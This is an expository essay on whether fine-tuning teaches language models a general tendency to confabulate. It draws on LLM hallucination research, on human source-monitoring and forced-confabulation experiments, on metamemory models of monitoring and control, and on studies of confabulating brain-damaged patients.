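# Can fine-tuning teach a language model a general disposition to confabulate?

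## What it would mean to teach a model to confabulate

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to give a model new facts, a new task or a new manner. As a side effect, the model may then state falsehoods about matters the examples didn't cover.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied a small-scale version of the problem. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The model learned to complete sentences like "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with the right word, in this case "Shanghai". Once it could do this for everyone in the training set, the researchers fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed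 within the first few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training set restored part of the lost performance but did not prevent the initial drop.

For a person who appeared in neither set, a model does best by giving each birthplace or employer a probability that matches how common it is in the population. This is the only way such a model can show doubt, since none of its training sentences contains the words "I don't know". The model did worse than this baseline because it put too much weight on particular wrong answers, although it was less confident than it was about people it had learned. This overconfidence about strangers appeared during the original training, at the same time as the model's first real knowledge of individuals. It was therefore present before fine-tuning, which caused the collapse on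 familiar people.

In a realistic case, a developer who wants a model to write biographies trains it on requests paired with human-written texts. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) points out that those texts may require knowledge the model lacks, and that training on them then encourages hallucination. It is an open question what the model learns from a biography of someone it knows nothing about. It may learn the facts about that person. It may also learn a broader habit of answering requests for biographies with fluent detail, whether or not it knows anything about the person.

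### How a model comes to state falsehoods

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Thousands of these small adjustments make "Paris" the likely continuation of "The capital of France is", without anyone entering the fact directly. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

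Fine-tuning nudges the model in the same way, but with a much smaller set of texts, often questions paired with example answers. Each example contains a fact or other content, but it also demonstrates a way of responding, including the length, the tone and the fact that an answer was given at all. Nothing in the update indicates which of these the developer wanted the model to learn.

Falsehoods would arise even if every training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by linking the writing of true statements to the easier job of recognising them. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Any language model can serve as a crude judge of validity: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Test this judge on a mixture that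 is half valid statements and half random errors, and call its failure rate err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors, err, then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that the paper argues is small after pretraining. Birthdays show the bound at work. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model that never met the fact cannot tell a true birthday from a false one, and err_iiv is large. The model must therefore generate many wrong birthdays. The paper derives a rule of thumb from this: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, but only by failing to model the text.

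Later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for its failure to do so. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has a chance p of being right, it scores p on average and a blank scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is, and developers who tune their models to such benchmarks train them to guess. This is a good explanation of why models across the industry guess when they are unsure, but it leaves open how fine-tuning on a few thousand examples about unknown people affects a particular model.

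### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, but they disagree on what the term covers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. Some definitions are broader than ordinary usage. In the survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 has hallucinated if the reference text lacks the date, even if the date is correct. Other definitions are much narrower. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues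 (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count only wrong answers to questions that the model got right before fine-tuning. The plainest definition, which is close to the one Kim and colleagues recommend, is a false statement that a model makes with no sign of doubt.

Many people who know the clinical vocabulary dislike the word "hallucination" because it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposed "confabulation" instead, the psychiatric term for making things up without recognising that they are wrong. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) agrees, and keeps "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which takes in sound and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and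 colleagues, 2024) adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness, and that healthy people also fill gaps in their stories without meaning to deceive. An early blog post, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), argued that models learn to confabulate because their training text nearly always gives the actual fact where one is due, so a model that lacks the fact has learned to put something plausible there.

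Calling a falsehood a confabulation assumes that the speaker does not intend to deceive and does not notice the error. Philosophers often add that the speaker believes the falsehood. It is disputed whether a language model can meet any of these conditions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that give words a literal meaning. If a model has no intentions at all, it meets the condition that a confabulator has no intent to deceive, as does any object, such as a broken thermometer, so the condition does little to pick out confabulators. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns more generally that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems look more human than they are. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, answer several arguments against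 crediting models with mental representations, including the argument that a system trained only on text cannot understand prompts about the outside world. If they are right, a model could represent one thing and state another, and whether it intended to deceive would be a real question in each case.

Awareness is even harder to judge. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then defended with a false claim. Shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Both models could often recognize the errors, but this did not stop them from making them when they answered. The models are old, but the result still leaves open which of two different faults is involved, failing to detect an error while answering or detecting it without changing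 the answer.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, would rather not use the word "confabulation". They observe that scholars of confabulation do not agree on a definition, and that the sense concerning memory applies to events from a person's own past, which a chatbot does not have. They reject "hallucination" on similar grounds. They also reject "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth, which Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recommends. Engineers do not agree on what "confabulation" means either. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the correct target of the drug sotorasib on one run and an incorrect one on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve it for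 errors that no rewording corrects.

Pantsar and Fabry have a strong case against using "confabulation" to explain what chatbots do, but a weaker one against using it as a description. De Boer and colleagues say that patients and models behave alike, in that both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally. The likeness in behaviour is enough for a working definition. A model confabulates when it presents invented content as fact, without a hedge, when asked for the truth. Whether anything inside the model registered the falsehood is a separate question to investigate.

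### Four steps of reach

A model with a general disposition to confabulate would do so even on questions that differ from its training examples in subject, kind and format. A few wrong answers are not enough to establish this. The effects of fine-tuning can generalize that far or much less, and this section divides that range into four steps.

1. Errors on facts close to the trained ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that Bergadena, a made-up name that sounds like a city's, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

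2. Errors on other subjects of the same kind. A model fine-tuned on the locations of cities would now also go wrong on who wrote a novel or founded a company. The subject has changed, but the task is still a short factual question with a short answer.

3. Fabrication in other formats and domains. The same model would invent a source in an essay, or call a function that does not exist in a computer program. Format needs its own test, because performance in one does not settle performance in another. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic biographies, measured errors on direct prompts separately from the share of falsehoods in free writing, and notes that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For code, *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gives an idea of what to look for. It tested 17 models on requests for things that are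 theoretically impossible or that merely sound as if they exist, and 66% of the resulting hallucinations were confident fabrications. Among the three models that hallucinated least, 29% of the hallucinations came with some hedge, against 4% for the two oldest models.

4. Fabrication even when the prompt invites abstention and the scoring rewards it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the first author's birthday, and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. That prompt invited silence without paying for it. A stricter one would announce a penalty: one point for a right answer, minus three for a wrong one, zero for "I don't know". Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%, and a model that goes on supplying dates at much worse odds has lost its last excuse.

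Errors near the training facts should not count as a disposition to confabulate, since simple loss of knowledge would produce them, as when someone crams the capitals of one continent and then muddles those of another. Errors on unrelated short questions are only slightly stronger evidence, because the memory damage may be wide, or the model may have learned a habit of always giving short questions a short answer. That habit would not explain fabrication in essays and code, but very broad forgetting still could. Inviting the model to abstain helps test this, because a model that had merely lost facts, and could still tell that it had lost them, would abstain.

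A general disposition to confabulate requires both reach and persistence, though. A model that invents birthdays even when wrong answers are penalized, but writes honest code, has a persistent, local fault. Because models such as DeepSeek-V3 already ignore invitations to abstain, the evidence about fine-tuning is the increase in confabulation over the same model before fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning on a narrow set does carry a model up all four steps, it could have done so by changing any of four things, or several at once. It may have damaged the stored knowledge, so that the right fact is missing or can't be retrieved. It may have disabled or weakened the model's check on what it knows, so that it no longer detects when a fact is missing. It may have made the model more willing to answer, so that it makes a specific claim however weak the grounds. Or it may have changed the character the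 model presents, from a careful assistant to a speaker who is careless or dishonest about facts, with invented answers as one symptom among others.

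## How people judge where a memory came from

Psychologists who study human memory divide the ability to check what one knows into parts, and their experiments show that one part can fail while the others still work. Their starting point is that memories aren't labeled with their origin, so a person has to work out where a memory came from and can get this wrong. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it, or whether you saw the defendant holding a knife or heard about the knife later.

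### Cues to a memory's source

Source monitoring means judging where a memory came from. Reality monitoring is the part of it that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. The psychologist Marcia Johnson coined the term, and she and Carol Raye published a model of it in 1981. In their model, memories of real events tend to hold more sensory detail, such as colours and sounds, and more context, such as the time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to hold more traces of the mental work that produced them. These differences are only averages. A memory of a daydream can be more vivid than a memory of a real event, so a person who judges by vividness will sometimes pick the wrong source.

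*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) widened this into a general framework that also covers how people tell apart two outside sources, such as a friend and a newspaper, or two inner ones, such as saying a sentence aloud and only thinking it. It also applies to people who absorb fiction as fact, and to cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own.

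People can quickly judge where a memory came from by the qualities of the memory itself. If they remember a news story as a voice without pictures, they probably heard it on the radio. They can also reason more slowly from other knowledge. Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real* gives the example of a vivid memory of flying through the air with arms outstretched, which must come from a dream or a daydream because people can't fly. Someone who remembers a conversation with a person they have never met can reach the same conclusion.

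Traces of mental effort help people recognize later that they imagined something, so things that are easy to imagine are harder to tell apart from things they saw. In one experiment, people saw whole and half versions of symmetrical shapes, and researchers told some of them to picture the halves as complete. This group later had more trouble than a control group remembering which shapes had been whole when the shapes were symmetrical about a vertical axis, which makes them easy to complete mentally. The two groups did equally well when the shapes were symmetrical about a horizontal axis, presumably because completing those shapes took enough effort to leave a trace.

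In *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, Johnson, Kounios and Reeder found that people recognize an item before they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it. Their accuracy about the source then develops faster for imagined items than for perceived ones. Someone who answers in a hurry may therefore have little to go on but a sense of familiarity.

People demand more evidence that a memory is real on some occasions than on others. A story told over dinner needs less checking than testimony in court, so a person may accept a memory at dinner that they would reject as a witness.

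### An imagined event remembered as seen

Suppose a woman in her kitchen hears glass break in the next room and pictures a vase falling off its shelf. A month later, someone asks whether she saw the vase fall.

Her memory now contains a real sound, a real time and place, and an imagined picture. The picture came to her without effort, so it left little trace of having been made up. When she thinks back, the sound and the picture return together, along with the room and the time of day. Real events usually leave this mixture of detail, so she quickly judges that she saw the vase fall. In casual conversation she would probably stop there. If she were filling in an insurance claim, she might set a stricter criterion, think it through, and realize that nobody at the sink can see the shelf. She can make this correction only if she remembers where she stood.

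Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, tested this kind of case in two experiments. People were more likely to falsely remember seeing an event when they had heard it and also pictured it than when they had only heard it, only pictured it, or imagined both the sight and the sound. The real sound apparently made the imagined picture more convincing. Errors fell when people considered the possible sources or examined the features of their memories more carefully, which supports the idea of an adjustable criterion. Kahan, Mohsen and colleagues (1999), in *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, found a similar confusion with taste. People tasted some fruits and imagined tasting others. A week later, in one of the experiment's two conditions, they tended to say that they had tasted fruits they had only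 imagined tasting.

Correcting a false memory may change what a person believes without changing what comes to mind. Nautilus describes research in which participants learned that an incident they remembered had never happened. Most stopped believing in it, but the memory stayed as vivid as before.

People can make these errors even when they feel confident. *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, by Sanders, Cowell and colleagues, follows up an earlier finding that strengthening people's memory for an item can increase the number of confident mistakes they make about its source. One explanation is that remembering the item well also makes people confident about where they encountered it. In 13 experiments with 7,510 participants, Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, found that people remember who voiced an opinion better than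 who stated a fact. They argue that an opinion reveals more about the speaker, which helps the listener connect the two.

### Witnesses who have to invent an answer

Nobody pushed the woman in the vase example to imagine anything, but Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues have run experiments in which an interviewer pushes people to make up details. In the first, which Jennifer Ackil and Zaragoza published in 1998, children and college students watched nine minutes of the film *Looking for Miracles*. An interviewer then questioned them about it, including about details that never appeared in the film. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while the control group was told to answer only when certain. After a delay, everyone took a source test, in which they said whether they remembered seeing a given detail in the film or only discussing it in the interview. Participants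 who had invented answers sometimes remembered their inventions as part of the film.

*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) pooled 12 studies of this kind, with 25 comparisons and 1,387 participants. The pooled effect was a Hedges' g of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00), which is medium-sized by the usual conventions. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. The effect varied a great deal, and the predicted range for the true effect in a future study was −0.84 to 2.05.

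Part of this variation arises because the pool mixes two comparisons. Nine of the studies compared forced inventions with a control condition, and there the effect was larger, at 0.87. The other three compared people who had to answer with people who could say "I do not know" but sometimes made something up anyway. For example, one showed a film of a carjacking and asked what logo was on the suspect's shirt, which had no logo. In these three studies the effect reversed, to −0.36, meaning that voluntary inventions led to more false memories than forced ones. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that an answer people come up with freely has more of the qualities of a real memory. People may also volunteer mainly the answers they already half believe, in which case some of the error was there before the interview ended.

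When the interviewer responded to an invented answer with "That's right" instead of a neutral "O.K.", participants had more false memories a week later and were more confident in them. Time also matters, at least when people invent whole events. In one film a camp counsellor loses her balance, falls and knocks food off a table. The interviewer told participants that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank and name the culprit. A week later there was no robust sign that they remembered the prank as real, but after eight weeks many did. Zaragoza and her colleague Quin Chrobak think that an invention is more likely to become a false memory when it explains something the witness really saw.

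Riesthuis and colleagues caution that the effect appeared mainly when researchers compared different items within the same people. When they compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.32 and its confidence interval included zero. This weakens the finding less than it seems to, because all nine comparisons between forced and voluntary inventions used separate groups, and their reversed results lower that average. A harder objection to answer is that the interviewer supplies some false information before the witness invents anything. A question about the logo on a shirt, for example, implies that there was a logo. This could explain why a witness later remembers a logo, but not why they remember the particular logo they made up.

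These experiments show that people can come to believe specific things they invented, but not that inventing answers makes people readier to invent others. Riesthuis and colleagues pooled results on how many false details people reported about matters the interviewer had already raised. To test for a wider readiness to invent, an experimenter would have to show the same people a second, unrelated film, ask new unanswerable questions and let everyone decline to answer. The comparison with fine-tuning is also loose, because a model that trains on unfamiliar biographies learns from details that somebody else wrote. It is more like a witness who picks up false details from an interviewer than one who has to make them up.

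### Memory, monitoring and control

A witness may give a wrong answer because the right one is missing from memory, because they failed to notice that the answer was doubtful, or because they noticed and gave it anyway. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) provides the standard vocabulary for separating these cases. It divides the mind into an object level, where learning and remembering take place, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an activity such as studying a word or searching for a name. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so a person deciding whether to answer also needs monitoring, even if it is inaccurate.

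People who recall less can still be better at judging what they will recognize. In Nelson and Narens's early experiments, people judged which number-word pairs they would later recognize. Their judgements were very consistent but predicted almost nothing. A later experiment compared people who had seen each item once with people who had studied until they could recall each item. The first group took an immediate test and recalled 35% of the items. Some of the others took their test three weeks later and recalled only 25%, yet they were better at judging which of the forgotten answers they would recognize. In this delayed group, 86% of people made judgements that pointed in the right direction, compared with 63% in the first group, a figure that could have been due to chance. Nelson and Narens concluded that people need to have learned something reasonably well before they can monitor it,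 even if they can't currently recall it.

When people monitor their memory poorly, they also control their studying poorly. Nelson and Leonesio told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get every one right. The students stopped far too early and recalled 49% of the items. Stopping was reasonable given what they believed about their own memory, but that belief was wrong.

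People can sometimes say "I don't know" without first searching their memory and failing. Nelson and Narens point to experiments in which people correctly reported that they couldn't recall something, and did so in less time than a search of memory would have taken. A quick sense that they have never come across the information may be enough.

### Forced and free report

To measure memory separately from the willingness to answer, researchers ask the same questions in two ways. The person must answer every question in forced report, guessing if necessary, but may leave questions blank in free report. The forced answers show what the person can produce, and comparing them with the free answers shows how well the person chooses which questions to leave blank. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat (2014) describe a fuller version that also collects confidence ratings.

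Free report also needs two scores. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith distinguish quantity, the share of everything there was to remember that a person reports correctly, from accuracy, the share of the given answers that are correct. In their example, a witness who saw five people at a scene and correctly names three of them scores 60% on quantity and 100% on accuracy. If the witness adds a fourth name that is wrong, quantity stays at 60% but accuracy drops to 75%. Under forced report the two scores are the same.

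Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, model a free answer in three stages. Memory produces the best candidate answer. Monitoring gives it an assessed probability of being correct, Pa. Control compares this with a response criterion, Prc, and the person gives the answer if

Pa ≥ Prc

and withholds it otherwise. The person sets the criterion according to the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones. If monitoring is useless, so that confident answers are no more often right than doubtful ones, leaving some questions blank loses correct answers without making the rest more accurate. A person who is certain of every answer gains nothing from free report either, because they never use the blanks.

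Koriat and Goldsmith first tested the effect of changing the penalty for wrong answers. Seventy-one students had to answer all 60 general-knowledge questions on a test and rate their confidence in each answer. They then retook the test with the option of leaving blanks. Both groups earned one shekel for each right answer, but one group lost one shekel for each wrong answer and the other lost ten. The researchers used each student's choices to estimate how confident the student had to be to give an answer. This criterion averaged 0.61 in the first group and 0.84 in the second. The students facing the larger penalty gave fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers were right. They also gave somewhat fewer right answers in total, once the researchers adjusted for this group's better score on the first test.

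Their second experiment weakened monitoring instead. Thirty students answered a mixture of ordinary questions and misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. To rule out a difference in difficulty, the researchers put together a comparison set of ordinary and very hard questions that matched the misleading set in accuracy when students had to answer every question. Students got 11.2% of the matched set right and 11.8% of the misleading set. When they could leave blanks, 63% of the answers they gave to the matched set were correct, against 21% for the misleading set. They required about the same confidence before answering misleading questions as ordinary ones. Their memory was equally poor on both sets, but they were much worse at noticing their errors on the misleading one.

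### Sensitivity and threshold

Two rates make it easier to see the difference between these experiments. The hit rate is the share of known items that a person answers. The false-alarm rate is the share of unknown items that the person answers. An item counts as known here if the person gets it right under forced report. (Koriat and Goldsmith use "hits" and "false alarms" differently, to describe how well their threshold rule fits people's choices.)

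Sensitivity is how well a person's answering separates known items from unknown ones. The threshold is how much confidence the person requires before answering, which is the criterion in Koriat and Goldsmith's model. A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A person who answers known and unknown items equally often has a d′ of zero, and a higher value means better separation. Koriat and Goldsmith's published averages give these approximate results:

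| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for errors | 81% | 19% | 1.8 |
| Large penalty for errors | 72% | 9% | 1.9 |
| Matched ordinary and hard questions | 77% | 6% | 2.3 |
| Misleading questions | 64% | 30% | 0.9 |

With a larger penalty, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fell, and sensitivity hardly changed. The students had become more cautious, but no better at telling what they knew from what they didn't. With misleading questions, the hit rate was lower and the false-alarm rate was much higher. A change of threshold alone could not produce this pattern, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

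d′ depends on an assumption about bell curves that is hard to check, so Nelson and Narens prefer gamma, a correlation that uses only the order of people's confidence ratings. Koriat and Goldsmith's data lead to the same conclusion with gamma, which was 0.90 between confidence and correctness for ordinary questions and 0.26 for misleading ones.

Some changes are harder to classify. Nelson and Narens report that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers in recall tests without changing how often they recall the right one. At Mount Everest, high altitude led people to give fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones. Nelson and Narens attribute the marijuana result to a shift in the threshold for giving an answer. A lower threshold would normally produce some extra right answers too, but it could add almost only errors if people were already confident of nearly every right answer they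 could produce. Alternatively, the drug might make wrong answers feel more convincing, which would be a failure of monitoring. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know not only how many errors people made but also how confident they were in each answer, including the ones they would have kept to themselves.

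## Confabulating patients: failed memory or failed checking?

Students who confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia have a brief, local failure of monitoring. Some people with brain damage make false statements about their own lives every day, just as confidently and with no intention to deceive. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two such patients, both women with severe amnesia. One, a retired psychiatrist in hospital after an artery burst at the front of her brain, thought she worked there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. The other, a young lawyer with an inflamed brain, searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court. Nothing around them supported these beliefs, which came from their old working habits, as is typical of patients who act on their confabulations.

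*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains that clinicians call a confabulation provoked if it answers a direct question and spontaneous if nothing outside the patient prompted it. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, set a stricter standard for the spontaneous kind. They counted ten of 29 patients with amnesia as spontaneous confabulators because they acted on their false ideas and were confused about the time, the place or their own situation. One man thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, even though they were visiting him regularly.

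Provoked confabulation takes more than one form. One man in the study gave 21 false answers in an interview but added only one wrong word when he recalled a word list. Another added 20 wrong words to the list but made up nothing when researchers asked him about people and places that don't exist. A chatbot's false answers resemble provoked confabulations because they come in reply to a prompt. Findings about patients who try to leave the ward to go to work may therefore apply less well to chatbots than findings about patients who only answer questions wrongly.

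### Why memory loss alone predicts "I don't know"

Suppose a doctor asks a patient with memory loss what she ate yesterday evening. If the memory is simply gone, she will recall nothing and should say that she doesn't know. Memory loss alone therefore doesn't explain why some patients give false answers.

Many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate. The most famous is Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of his own life after surgeons treated his epilepsy in 1953 by removing tissue from both sides of his brain. The tissue included the hippocampus, which people need to store and relive events. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reviewed studies of people with hippocampal damage on both sides and found no equivalent of confabulation. These patients get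 some facts wrong, but their accounts are consistent and they generally know that their memory is poor.

Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, looked at patients who had done about equally badly on a test of verbal memory. Some confabulated spontaneously and others did not. The amount of memory they had lost can't explain this difference, so something else must have failed in the confabulators.

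That something need not be a check, however, because memory can also fail by supplying the wrong content instead of none. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) argues that a working hippocampus receives distorted information from damaged areas elsewhere and turns it into what feels like a personal memory. It cites a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage. Schnider replies that confabulators can have very extensive hippocampal damage, citing the young lawyer's case. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that the inflammation in her right hippocampus was only mild.

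Even if Dalla Barba and La Corte are right about the hippocampus, their account doesn't explain why patients fail to reject the wrong answers that come to mind. Healthy people also think of wrong answers but usually reject them, so a theory of confabulation has to explain the difference.

### Searching memory and checking the result

In his theory of strategic retrieval, Morris Moscovitch distinguishes memories that come to mind by themselves from memories that a person has to search for. Someone trying to remember last Tuesday might think of what they usually do on Tuesdays, look for something that set this one apart, and ask whether what they find fits. Moscovitch proposes that damage to the underside of the frontal lobes disrupts this searching and checking, so patients accept the first thing that comes to mind. Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice have a similar model, in which one process specifies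 what to look for and another edits the results.

Moscovitch and Melo (1997) gave people cue words and asked for related personal experiences and historical events. Confabulating patients supplied more wrong details about both. Gilboa and colleagues (2006) asked patients who acted on their false ideas to retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and these patients also supplied more wrong details. Errors in retelling fairy tales are hard to explain if confabulation is confusion about one's own past, because nobody remembers a fairy tale as something that happened to them.

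Retelling a story tests memory and checking together, though. A wrong detail may come from a distorted memory of the story, or from a failure to reject something that doesn't belong in it. Koriat and Goldsmith's comparison of forced and free report would help separate these two causes.

### Telling the present from the past

Schnider thinks the failed check is much simpler and faster than the one Moscovitch proposes. He calls it reality filtering, and it tests only whether a thought relates to what is going on now.

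His test for it uses a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once. People say whether they have already seen each picture in the series. Up to an hour later, they repeat the task with the same pictures in a different order, counting only repetitions within the new series. They can rely on familiarity in the first run, but in the second every picture looks familiar, so they have to sense whether they saw it earlier in that run or only in the first.

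The score, called temporal context confusion, compares false alarms with correct detections (hits) in each run:

TCC = (false alarms ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ hits in run 1)

Suppose a patient detects 30 repetitions in each run and makes 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second. The score is 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. Subtracting the first run's ratio removes much of the effect of poor memory, since a patient who can't retain pictures at all will already do badly in that run. In Nahum and colleagues' study, spontaneous confabulators averaged 0.52 and the other amnesic patients 0.18. In earlier studies, a score of 0.3 had separated the two groups.

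The same patients also had trouble giving up an expectation that no longer held. They had to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several trials and then switched to the other. When the disk did not appear where they expected it, spontaneous confabulators chose the same face again on the next trial 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Schnider compares this to the psychiatrist, who kept looking for her patients though she never found them. He suggests that reality filtering uses extinction, an ability that even sea slugs and fruit flies have. In extinction, an animal stops responding to a signal once the expected reward no longer follows it.

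Recordings of electrical brain activity in healthy people suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before the person has fully recognized it. Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory like "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" so quickly. But Schnider's filter only has to detect that the thought has no connection with the present. Their stronger objection is that the two runs of the picture test are at most an hour apart, while patients bring up routines from years ago. Schnider's best answer is that patients' false alarms declined as they recovered and stopped confabulating, which suggests that the test measures something connected with the illness.

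The test can also miss the problem. One patient was so wary of the second run that he said no to every picture, and so made no false alarms. When the researchers told him that correct detections counted too, he made the typical errors. His caution had hidden poor monitoring, much as a stricter threshold can make any unreliable judge look accurate. Schnider also concedes that the test may predict confabulation poorly when researchers choose patients by the cause of their brain damage and don't match them for the severity of their amnesia. Only a fairly small share of patients who confabulate in conversation do badly on the test.

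Dalla Barba and La Corte instead propose that confabulating patients have a distorted sense of their own time. One 67-year-old woman, asked how her illness had begun, said that she had had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Someone who didn't know her age would have had no reason to doubt her. In one study they cite, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Most were habits and routines that the patient mistook for a particular event. Patients do the same with the future, and may say they are going to work tomorrow when they stopped working long ago.

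Serra and colleagues tested this idea by showing people some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to mistake the repeated items for ones they had seen only once, and other amnesic patients did not. The idea helps explain what patients confabulate about, which a general failure of checking would not. It explains less well why they add false details to fairy tales, or why one patient told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend. There was no friend, and no evidence that he had ever made such a visit. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits the situation, the damaged system produces the most plausible explanation available.

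They also object to monitoring theories in general. They argue that if part of the brain sorts true memories from false ones before a person is aware of them, the theory assumes a little person inside the head who does the sorting. This would be a serious problem if checking required understanding, but it doesn't have to. Koriat and Goldsmith's threshold rule only compares two numbers, as a thermostat does.

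Patients confabulate mostly about themselves, which fits both Schnider's theory and Dalla Barba's. In the interview that Nahum and colleagues used, patients gave an average of 6.1 false answers to questions about their own lives and current situation, but 0.8 to questions about general knowledge. Of the 19 patients who took the interview, 18 gave at least one false answer to the personal questions, and five gave at least one to the general knowledge questions. Their tendency to confabulate is severe but not general across subjects, whereas the false answers that worry language model developers are mostly about the outside world.

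### Executive deficits, gap-filling and motivation

An older explanation attributes confabulation to amnesia combined with damage to executive functions, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a habitual response. Amnesia leaves a gap in memory, and poor executive control fails to stop a false answer from filling it. Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* calls a version of this the "dual-lesion" hypothesis. Some patients stop confabulating as their executive functions recover, which supports this explanation.

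However, executive tests often fail to distinguish confabulators from other people with amnesia. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the spontaneous confabulators did about as well as the other patients at listing words, repeating digits and naming the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. They did worse on one executive measure, the extra time needed to connect items on a page when switching between two sequences. This measure also correlated strongly (0.86) with the number of false answers in the interview, so a loss of mental flexibility may matter more for provoked confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte conclude from other patients that an executive deficit is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation.

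These results are evidence against the idea that a general executive deficit causes spontaneous confabulation. They are weaker evidence against the idea that patients fail to check their memories, because naming ink colours doesn't require judging whether a memory is true.

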